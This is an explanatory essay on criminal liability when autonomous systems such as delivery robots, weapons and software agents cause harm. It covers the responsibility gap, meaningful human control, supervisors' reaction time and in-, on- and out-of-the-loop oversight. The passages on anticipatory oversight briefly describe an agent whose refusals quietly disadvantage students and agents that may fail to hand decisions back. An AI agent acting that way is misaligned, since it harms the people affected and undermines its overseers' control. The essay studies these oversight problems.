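# Human supervision of autonomous systems and criminal responsibility

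## Autonomous systems and the fault that criminal law requires

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, some weapons and many software agents. When such a system causes harm that would be a crime if a person had done it, prosecutors need a human whose own conduct and state of mind fit the definition of an offence, and they may not find one. One proposed remedy is real-time supervision, in which a person watches the system while it operates and can stop or correct it before harm occurs.

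Suppose a company runs heavy delivery robots on city pavements. The robots steer themselves and adjust their routes from experience. A supervisor remotely watches the camera feeds of twenty-one robots and can stop any of them with a button. One robot, which has learned to save time by cutting the corner of a crossing, runs into a pedestrian, who falls and dies. The supervisor was looking at another robot that had got stuck behind a parked van.

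### Conduct, cause and state of mind

For a serious crime, the prosecution must normally prove two elements. The *actus reus*, or conduct element, is an act or a failure to act where there was a duty. The *mens rea* is the mental element. Sachoulidou explains in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) that conduct counts only if it comes from self-reflection and free will, so the robot's own turn across the kerb does not qualify. That leaves human conduct at some distance from the death. Engineers wrote and trained the steering software, a manager decided that one person could watch twenty-one robots, and the supervisor did not press the button.

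Failing to act is usually not a crime. A passer-by who saw the robot coming and kept quiet would not be guilty of homicide. The supervisor differs because stopping the robot was her job, and a statute or contract can make such a job a legal duty (known in civil law as a guarantor position). Sachoulidou endorses the view of another criminal lawyer, Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi, that someone who takes on the role of supervisor should not escape liability, provided the law prescribes the duty. Sachoulidou adds that the duty achieves little unless the supervisor can actually control what happens next, and long passive watching or a shortage of time can take that control away.

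The conduct must also have caused the death. Courts usually begin by asking whether the death would have happened without it or, where the charge is a failure to act, whether the missing act would have prevented the death. If the robot turned half a second before it hit the pedestrian, the supervisor might have been too late even if she had been watching the right screen, and then her inattention did not cause the death. With the engineers, it can be hard to identify who was at fault. Weigend writes in *Forms of Robot Liability* (2024) that so many people from different firms contribute to a robot that investigators may struggle to find the source of a malfunction, let alone the person who culpably produced it. Learning makes this harder, because the robot may have come to behave in ways its makers never had in mind. Sachoulidou would rather admit that nobody is responsible than convict someone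 on a simplified account of causation, which in her view would violate the principle of guilt and use that person merely as a means of reducing impunity.

Criminal law distinguishes several grades of the mental element. A supervisor who wants the pedestrian dead and lets the robot keep going acts with intention. If she doesn't want him dead but realises that the robot is practically certain to kill him, she acts with knowledge. She is reckless if she consciously takes a serious and unjustified risk. For example, she has seen the robot cut the corner twice that morning and understands that someone may get hurt, but leaves it in service because stopping it would hurt her delivery figures. She is negligent, even if she was unaware of the danger, if a reasonable person in her position would have noticed it and dealt with it, though in many countries only a gross lapse supports a conviction for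 homicide.

Common-law countries use these grades. German law has no separate category of recklessness. It divides the same cases between conditional intent, where the person foresees the harm and accepts it, and conscious negligence, where the person foresees the harm but trusts that it will not happen. These differences matter because there is no international criminal law of robots, as Gless, Silverman and Weigend pointed out in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), so each country must apply its own general rules. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (2025) sets out the answers country by country.

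Sachoulidou expects most criminal cases involving AI to depend on whether someone was negligent. Such a charge may fail because a person is negligent only about harm that he or she could have foreseen, and a system that keeps learning may do things that nobody could have foreseen. Gless and colleagues accept that releasing a self-teaching robot among people may itself be negligent, because anyone can foresee that it might somehow get out of control. Applied without limits, however, this reasoning would make nearly every operator of a learning robot guilty as soon as the robot hurt someone. Because many robots do so much good, they propose to limit guilt to operators who failed to take reasonable measures against the risk. The opening chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024) similarly suggests that the mere release of an unpredictable robot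 might be treated as criminal negligence while such robots are new, but favours strict licensing and civil compensation in the long run.

### What civil courts do differently

The pedestrian's family may find it much easier to win in a civil court. Civil courts mainly make someone pay for the loss rather than condemning and punishing them as criminal courts do. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. In common-law countries, a civil claimant wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, although many continental systems require more.

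Civil law also makes far more use of strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. A legislature can require a robot's owner or manufacturer to pay for any damage the robot causes, and make insurance compulsory, without settling who was at fault. Criminal law has strict liability too, but mostly for regulatory offences, because most lawyers think it unjust to punish people who did nothing blameworthy. In *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Canato favours relying mainly on strict liability outside the criminal courts, because guilt beyond reasonable doubt will often be impossible to prove when an AI system has caused the harm.

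Gless and Whalen-Bridge observe in their opening chapter that criminal investigators are likely to become involved after a serious accident, whatever the insurer pays. The investigators will want to know whether an individual (or, in some countries, a company) committed an offence.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much an investigator can find depends on what the company left for people to do. If the robot waits at every kerb until the supervisor approves the crossing, she is a human *in* the loop, because the system cannot act without her. In the invented case she is *on* the loop, because the robot crosses by itself while she watches and can intervene. If the company had nobody approving or watching the robots' actions as they happened, people would be *out of* the loop.

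The conduct a court examines depends on the arrangement. If a person in the loop approves a fatal crossing, the prosecution can point to that approval as the act. A person on the loop has typically failed to act, so the prosecution must also prove that the person had a duty to intervene and that intervening would have prevented the death. When people are out of the loop, the court can examine only earlier decisions, such as how the company tested the robot and why it released it.

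A "fully autonomous" system can still be supervised, because autonomy concerns who selects the action and supervision concerns who can stop it. The US Department of Defense built this distinction into its 2023 directive on weapons. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it expressly includes weapons that operators can override.

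According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse it with narrower labels such as "operator-supervised". US military policy does not require every such weapon to have a human in the loop, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule.

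### The responsibility gap

The loop distinctions rest on an older idea, that people answer for what they control. In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study mainly of German law, Kızılırmak puts control "at the heart of liability". The best-known argument based on this idea is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

Matthias reasoned that an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who is responsible for what the machine does. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who runs it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible. This division does not work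 for a learning machine, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters in use, which no manual can list. One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The maker could not predict the gallop, and the parents had only switched on a toy. In such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them, which Matthias called the responsibility gap.

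He accepted that accidents without a culprit already happened, but worried that they would multiply as learning machines spread. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss. He also treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his argument less precise than a criminal lawyer would want. The parents might deserve some reproach for buying the robot without coming close to committing a crime.

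Matthias considered human supervision but seems to have rejected it too quickly. Writing about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, he remarked that if every machine could have a human expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine. He also thought supervision was impossible when the machine has better information than the person, or when it works too fast and over too many variables, like the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. But one employee watching twenty-one robots still replaces many couriers, so a supervised machine can be worth having. Stopping a machine also often takes less knowledge than running it. A caretaker who could never schedule sixteen lifts can shut down the one whose doors keep closing on people. Whether a person can do so in time is a separate, empirical question, and Matthias offered no experiments on it.

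Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one in culpability, where the people involved in a harm have a legitimate excuse and nobody can fairly be blamed. There can also be a gap in moral accountability, as when the people who built and ran the delivery robot cannot explain, to one another or to the pedestrian's family, why it turned. If the city owned the robots, there could be a gap in public accountability, because officials would owe the public an explanation that only a private contractor could give. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm beforehand. Engineers or managers may not see that they have this duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

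Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. Large organisations have long caused harms for which no single member is culpable, and AI adds opacity and involves more people. They discuss the opposite view, which they attribute to Simpson and Müller. On that view, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, provided the builders took all reasonable precautions, and it can accept the same of AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know roughly what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but that this is still disputed for AI. Their reply is good for now, but it will weaken as standards for particular machines settle.

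The culpability gap matters most for criminal law, but the other gaps affect what a conviction can achieve. Convicting the supervisor would assign blame for the pedestrian's death, but the manager who gave her twenty-one screens could carry on as before.

### Punishing the machine

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Hallevy set out three models of liability. In the first, the machine is the innocent instrument of a guilty person. In the second, a person is liable for offences that were the natural and probable consequence of using the machine. In the third, the machine itself is directly liable, and if it meets the conduct and mental elements of an offence, it is as fit for conviction as a corporation.

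Conventional opinion is against holding robots criminally responsible. Gless and colleagues explain that German theorists tie a criminal act to an autonomous will and punishment to blame, and a robot neither sets its own goals nor understands that it has done wrong. Canato argues that punishing a machine would not serve the purposes of punishment, because a machine cannot deserve retribution and retraining it is a repair, not rehabilitation in the legal sense. Weigend rejects the comparison with corporations because a corporation makes decisions through its governing bodies, can compensate victims and can respond to the threat of a fine, and robots at present can do none of this.

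Some of these objections depend on the limits of current machines. Gless and colleagues were writing about the robots of 2016 and allowed that a machine capable of self-reflection would reopen the question. Abbott and Sarch's case against punishing AI, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), should hold for longer because it depends less on what machines lack. They think a coherent theory of AI punishment is possible. Destroying an offending system would deprive its owners of a valuable asset, giving developers a reason to take care, and public condemnation might console victims. They still reject the idea because modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with far less upheaval.

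### Three answers

If the machine cannot be held criminally responsible for the pedestrian's death, the question is which people can be, and there are three main views. The first is that dangerous autonomous systems should have a live supervisor, so that someone can prevent the harm and has a clear duty to do so. The International Association of Penal Law has taken this view on weapons. Digital Justice's *Polish Report on International Criminal Law & Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that the association's colloquium in Opatija, Croatia, adopted resolutions treating human supervision as imperative. Critics of such a duty fear that it will put the blame on the supervising employee, who had less say over the robot than almost anyone else in the company and perhaps no meaningful human control over it. Others would hold the people and firms behind the system responsible without requiring a live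 supervisor. They would place guarantor duties on those who release the system and organisational fault on the company, and would accept that harm within a permissible risk is not a crime.

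## What a human supervisor needs to have real control

A person can supervise a robot without having any real control over it. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the British campaign group Article 36 made *meaningful human control* the standard phrase for real control. It means enough control that one can fairly attribute the system's conduct to a person. Many governments adopted the phrase, partly because it was vague enough to suit people who disagreed, so philosophers and lawyers have had to work out what it requires.

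### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave an account of real control that much later work builds on. It starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. According to the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons to act differently, and if that process was the person's own. An agoraphobic who can't bring himself to step outside and help an injured stranger lacks this kind of control, although nobody is holding him back. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and adapts both requirements to machines.

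The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a range of situations, including ones that have not yet come up. One example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The delivery robot that cut the corner has a similar defect. On an empty crossing the short cut saves time and hurts nobody, so the robot appears to be doing what the company wants. But the company also wants its robots not to knock people down, and this one would have cut the corner whether or not a pedestrian was there.

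The reasons a system must respond to can come from people other than its supervisor. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules made by public authorities, whatever the person inside thinks of them. A machine with limited abilities can also satisfy the tracking condition. A car that cannot cope with cyclists can still satisfy it if the city gives the car a separate lane.

The *tracing* condition requires the system's conduct to be traceable to at least one person who helped to design, deploy or operate it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The standard example is a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed, but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

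Suppose the manager of the delivery company knows that the robots learn short cuts but regards safety as the supervisor's job. The supervisor knows that people will blame her for an accident, but nobody has told her about the short cuts. The tracing condition fails because it requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in armed forces, between programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

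A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why she is culpable. The conditions also don't require anyone to be watching, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can control a system from a distance and through decisions they made much earlier. This makes the theory flexible but limits its use in a criminal trial because, as they acknowledge, criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Tracing may identify someone who understood the robot, but the prosecution must still prove what that person could have done about a particular death.

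### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from the jobs a person has to do when a weapon can select its own targets. One is to be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have misidentified school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. People rarely make such mistakes, so a person can be a useful check even on a machine that makes fewer errors overall.

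The supervisor must also have enough control over the weapon that a court could justly convict them if it did something that amounted to a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini call such a person an "accountability attractor". Without one, commanders could plead that they had no way of predicting what the weapon would do, and the programmers and manufacturers could plead that they played only a small part. The label is a little unfortunate, because a company could make an employee attract accountability just by putting her name on a form, without giving her any real control over the weapon.

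The person's third job is to be a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a human being, not a machine, decides whether someone lives or dies. This job rests on a disputed idea of dignity. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a robot that kills a combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. The job also has no obvious counterpart in supervising delivery robots, which is not supposed to involve decisions to kill, but the other two jobs carry over without much change.

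How much control these jobs require depends on the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels, from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can call off the attack.
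5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

Under this proposal, if-then rules would match weapons to levels of human control, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets. Because its targets are objects and there is very little time, a supervisor with a veto (level 4) may be enough. The Harpy NG, also Israeli, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. In that time the enemy may move the radar next to a school, so that the facts the commander relied on at launch no longer hold. Loitering, learning and swarming all make a weapon harder to predict, so weapons that do these things need more human control. In a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians, level 3 may be enough even for attacks on people, because the person who approves the attack can still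 check whether the target is wounded or surrendering.

Where states have not agreed on an exception, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the top two levels. They rule out level 5, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets. Britain's Royal Air Force faced this problem with its early Brimstone missile, which could only search for targets by itself. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow that, so the air force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

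The same approach makes sense for civilian machines. A robot that follows a fixed route around a fenced factory may need only someone with a stop button, but one that learns its own routes past a primary school needs much more supervision.

### Five conditions, and what happens to blame without them

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective supervisors need causal power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. The first three also make a person morally responsible, so a supervisor who lacks one is both ineffective and hard to blame. They warn against assuming the same of legal responsibility, which varies between countries and areas of law. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the supervisor's work into monitoring, assessing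 the risk, deciding and intervening. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, insist that supervisors have information, authority and enough time to stop an action before it does harm.

Put together, these works suggest five practical conditions. Under the general rules of criminal law, the absence of each affects the supervisor's position differently:

- Information means that signs of danger reach the supervisor in time and in a form she can notice. Gaube and colleagues point out that such signs may be hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. If the robot's camera feed had frozen, the supervisor did not know about the pedestrian, so she was not reckless. She might be negligent if she had ignored the frozen picture for ten minutes. Otherwise, investigators should look at whoever designed or maintained the feed.
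- Understanding means that she can tell what the signs imply. She may see the robot leave its usual line and have no idea that this matters. If the company never trained her, the fault is more likely to be the company's. But a person who takes on a dangerous job knowing that she can't do it may be negligent for taking it on, much as the drunk driver is at fault for drinking.
- Authority means that she may stop the robot without asking anyone and without suffering for a false alarm. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave its errors alone. If only the shift manager can authorise a stop, much of the blame for a late one moves to the manager. This is a weaker excuse than the others, though, because a company rule does not physically prevent her from pressing the button when she can see that someone is about to die.
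- Time means that she can react before the harm occurs. If she could not, her inattention did not cause the death, and any fault lies in earlier decisions, such as how fast the robots travel and how many of them she has to watch.
- A working means to stop the system is more than a button on a screen. Sterz and colleagues give a broken stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", which only seems to let a person make a difference. A supervisor cannot be guilty of failing to do the impossible. If she deliberately let the robot run on, unaware that the button was dead, some countries might convict her of an attempt, but not of causing the death. Stopping must also make matters safer, which it does not if the robot halts on a tram line.

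### The time condition

The time condition can be written as a simple inequality:

detection + understanding + decision + action < time left to avoid the harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² ÷ (2 × 7), which is about 29 metres. Braking must therefore begin within the next 31 metres, which the car covers in about 1.6 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the obstacle, realise that the car is not going to stop, decide to intervene and apply the brakes.

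She will often have less than 1.6 seconds. If she works remotely, any delay in the video or in transmitting her command reduces that time. She also can't tell a faulty car from a working one until the point where it should start to brake. If the car normally brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, that point is 50 metres from the obstacle. If she waits to see whether it brakes, she has only about 1.1 seconds left after that point. She could avoid the problem by braking early every time, but then she would be driving the car herself.

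Braking too late to avoid a collision can still make it less severe. If the supervisor takes 1.8 seconds to start braking, the car hits the obstacle at 29 km/h instead of 72 km/h. A prosecutor could therefore concede that the collision was unavoidable and still argue that braking late would have saved the victim's life.

The easiest way to give a human supervisor more time is to slow the car down. At 10 metres per second, the car needs only about 7 metres to stop, and she has 5.3 seconds instead of the 1.6 she would have at a higher speed. But the company usually sets the speed. If it chooses one that leaves her 1.6 seconds, it has already decided, before she sits down, how much she can achieve, whatever experiments on human monitoring show about her reactions.

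### Approval before each action

If the system has to wait for approval, the supervisor has no deadline. A robot standing at the kerb harms nobody while she checks the road. But she still needs to be able to see the road and understand what she is approving.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a requirement of approval to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. In their view, a person who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgement is part of the process but does not oversee it. They go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, although they accept that one person can both approve actions and oversee the system. This restriction seems mostly a matter of definition. Someone who examines each crossing and refuses the dangerous ones is supervising the robot in any ordinary sense.

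A high volume of requests can also bring back time pressure. If each of the twenty-one robots reaches a crossing every two minutes, the supervisor receives 630 requests an hour and has less than six seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping under this kind of load. Some systems can't wait for a human decision at all, such as a car approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second.

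An approval may mean very little if the person had no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't blame me* with 274 volunteers who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to pick an action. Depending on the group, software offered them all six possible actions, four, two or only one, and they could also reject every action offered. Those with a single action made better decisions, because the software had removed the wrong ones, but they felt less responsible for a crash than any other group. Volunteers with two actions felt as responsible as those with four or six.

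The volunteers were not trained supervisors, and nothing real was at stake. The study also measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Still, their reaction seems sound. A company that gives its supervisor only one button to press may get better decisions, but it cannot treat her pressing it as her own judgement.

### One supervisor, many systems

A supervisor of several systems has to divide their attention among them. Suppose the robot supervisor looks at each of her twenty-one screens in turn for one second. After she looks away from a robot, she does not see it again for twenty seconds. If a danger arises at a random moment, she will take nearly ten seconds on average to look at the right screen, and only then can she begin to understand the danger. The 1.6 seconds in the car example would usually have passed before she looked.

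Alarms can direct the supervisor to the right screen, but only if the software detects the danger. A robot that has learned to treat a short cut as normal may not raise an alarm. Two robots may also need her attention at once. Suppose each robot needs it 2 per cent of the time, a little over a minute an hour, independently of the others. When one robot needs her, there is then about a one in three chance that at least one of the other twenty does too. The supervisor in the invented case was doing her job when she looked at a robot stuck behind a van. It would be hard to blame her for that choice unless something on the other screen was obviously more urgent.

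### Supervision before the system runs

Some actions are too fast for anyone to correct. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking. Nobody can intervene once it starts, but a person can decide beforehand how close an obstacle must be before the brakes engage. They call this *anticipatory* oversight, in contrast to watching the system live or reviewing its records afterwards. It differs from ordinary design because the person sets limits for a particular use and can revise them with experience. For example, the robot supervisor might start her shift by closing the street outside a school to robots at going-home time.

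Much of the interest in this idea comes from software agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats approving every step such an agent takes as impossible, and says live monitoring works only if there is a way to tell bad actions from merely unusual ones. Gaube and colleagues likewise think real-time oversight may not be feasible where several agents interact.

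*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes what a supervisor could do instead, using the example of an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Before it starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reads the records and revises the agenda.

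Reading an agent's records can reveal problems that no single action would. In one case, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. Someone reviewing the refusals one by one might well have approved them all.

Baum and colleagues argue that the group leader must answer for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. They mean that the people affected can demand an explanation from her. She can be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened, for instance because she wrote a careless agenda or never read the records. If the agenda was sound but the agent did not follow it, the software provider must answer.

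This duty to explain is moral, and a criminal court would still need proof of fault and causation. But the agenda and the records would give the court better evidence than it usually has of what a supervisor foresaw. Artzt and deVadoss also want the organisation to define an agent's authority in advance, and they think legal duties should follow from its decision to let the agent act without prior human review.

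Even when limits are set beforehand, a person is still needed later. When the agent hands a decision back, someone must have the information and time to deal with it, and the inequality applies again from that moment. The agent must also recognise when it should stop, which a malfunctioning agent may fail to do. Baum and colleagues accept that agendas and inspection records can become a show for regulators, and they doubt that current agents follow an agenda reliably enough. Where the risks are high, they want companies to hold such agents back until they are reliable enough.

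## The case for requiring a human supervisor

Supporters of this requirement argue that anyone who runs a dangerous autonomous system should have to keep a person in charge of it while it operates. They have made the case mostly in the debate about autonomous weapons. They give four reasons, which depend on different assumptions and do not all call for the same kind of supervisor.

### A person can prevent the harm

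Nobody can write a program that covers every situation a machine may meet. *Humanity in War?*, an article on autonomous weapons and criminal law, gives the example of a soldier too badly hurt to fight, whom the law of war protects much as it protects a civilian. An autonomous weapon has to distinguish this soldier from one who is still fighting, in conditions its programmers may never have imagined. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path. Since nobody can list all of a machine's mistakes in advance, it makes sense to require a human supervisor who can recognise them when they occur.

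The argument depends on the supervisor noticing mistakes in time, and on her own mistakes doing less harm than the ones she prevents. Suppose delivery robots make 10,000 crossings, one of which would injure someone. A supervisor who catches 60% of such dangers prevents 0.6 injuries on average. If she also stops 1% of safe crossings, she leaves about 100 robots standing in the road needlessly. She still prevents more injuries than she causes if one in a thousand of these stops injures someone, such as a cyclist who rides into the robot, because she then causes 0.1 injuries on average. But if one in a hundred does, she causes one injury on average, more than she prevents.

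This condition is easier to meet for attacking weapons than for air defence, because wrongly vetoing an attack often means only a missed target, while wrongly vetoing an interception lets an incoming rocket through.

### Someone will answer for it

Campaigners make the strongest version of the second argument. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told governments in Geneva that responsibility and accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations in 2024 and found "widespread recognition" that accountability depends on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that nobody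 can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, so the commander has to remain accountable.

Accountability can also help before anything goes wrong. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), argue that people behave differently when they know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. A supervisor who expects an investigator to ask what she was watching has a reason to pay attention to the system.

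The case for requiring a supervisor assumes that nobody else would answer for the harm without one, and that the supervisor deserves to answer for it. Meaningful human control is also a broader idea than live supervision. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a designer or commander can have it through decisions made long before the harm. A government could therefore accept everything in the campaigners' statement and still let a weapon fly without live supervision.

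### Grave decisions belong to moral agents

Hinds also objects to letting an algorithm decide who lives and who dies, even if the machine never malfunctions. She told Alabama Public Radio that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

According to the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), a machine cares about nobody and cannot recognise innocence or mercy, so it cannot choose to spare a civilian on the grounds that killing civilians is wrong. Programmers can only give it a stand-in for the moral rule, such as an instruction to shoot at armed figures in light blue uniforms when nobody else is close by. Proportionality is even harder to program, because a commander must weigh what is morally at stake in the battle to judge whether a military gain justifies the danger to civilians. People must also keep reinterpreting the principles of war as weapons and circumstances change,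 whereas chess has fixed rules and a known board.

Miller adds that these stand-ins will probably never match the judgement of a competent and responsible soldier. Better software could prove that prediction wrong, even if machines still did not act for moral reasons. The family of a man whom a tired soldier shot by mistake may take little comfort in the soldier's capacity for mercy. If machines killed fewer innocent people than soldiers did, supporters would have to explain why acting for moral reasons matters so much.

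The argument also requires the human being to make the decision. A person who approves each attack does so, but someone who watches and could call the attack off, yet does nothing, has left the choice of target to the machine. Miller nevertheless accepts some weapons with a human on the loop, under tight restrictions, and would ban those with the human out of the loop. A commander who selects a particular building before launch has arguably already made the grave decision, even if nobody monitors the missile afterwards.

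### A known duty gives criminal law a failure to punish

The fourth argument comes from lawyers. A soldier who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime under the existing rules. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Marta Bo starts from the case she expects to be most common, in which someone recklessly or negligently fails to stop a weapon that is attacking the wrong target.

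A failure to act is generally criminal only where there was a duty to act, and Bo finds that duty in the law of war. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to check the target. They must suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. National laws and military manuals generally impose these duties on individuals. A supervisor who bears them holds a guarantor position over a dangerous thing. Bo prefers this basis for liability to command responsibility, because that doctrine has so far presupposed human subordinates who commit crimes.

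Requiring a human supervisor appeals to prosecutors because the court can concentrate on what the supervisor saw, what she understood and whether she could have aborted the attack, instead of reconstructing why the software targeted a school. Bo thinks that this makes causation and the mental element easier to assess and closes part of the responsibility gap. Bo is probably right about the mental element, since it is easier to investigate what a person at a console knew than why a program produced a particular output. Causation remains hard to assess wherever the abort command might have come too late.

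Bo would punish a supervisor only if she had a clear duty and was able to fulfil it. Drawing on the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, she argues that the test is a person's practical ability to take precautions, especially their knowledge of the risks, whatever authority the regulations give them. She therefore wants a treaty that requires states to give people real control as well as duties, and national rules that specify who must do what at each stage of an attack. This proposal demands much more than a rule that every weapon must have a named supervisor.

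It also has a gap at the international level, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has no general provision for committing a crime by failing to act. Bo cites another lawyer, Knut Dörmann, who holds that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it shows an intent to attack civilians. The careless supervisor, whom Bo expects to be the typical defendant, could then be tried only in a national court, if at all.

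The argument depends on the other three. A legislature can always create a duty and punish people for neglecting it, but it needs a reason for the duty other than wanting someone to punish. Punishing a supervisor who ignores her screen makes sense if supervision prevents deaths or keeps a moral agent in charge of killing, but not if the duty exists only to give the law someone to convict.

### How far governments have accepted the idea

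Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Roff and Moyes wrote their paper for a meeting under the convention in April 2016, to help define "meaningful human control". They started from the premises that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

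Roff and Moyes set out what human control of a weapon requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must start the attack while that information is still accurate, and someone must be able to intervene in time. People must also be accountable for what happens.

Roff and Moyes wanted a human to make a legal judgement about each attack, so that a weapon could not move on to another attack without fresh orders. They admitted that nobody has settled where one attack ends and the next begins. An army could describe a day of strikes on every radar in a province as a single attack, and one judgement in the morning would then cover them all. They wanted an explicit requirement of human control partly to prevent armies from defining "attack" this broadly.

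In 2019 the group of government experts that meets under the convention adopted guiding principles. These call for people to operate such weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control", as quoted in *Humanity in War?*. But such a chain can exist without anyone in it watching the weapon. Bo sees the principles on accountability as part of a change in the talks, which had previously focused on whether the weapons could comply with the law.

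Diplomats have since continued to discuss whether people can exercise control over a weapon before it selects its target. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) accepted in a draft text that people can exercise control when they design and program a weapon, and again when a commander decides to activate it. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the expert group was discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and its chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise this indirectly, before the weapon selected its target.

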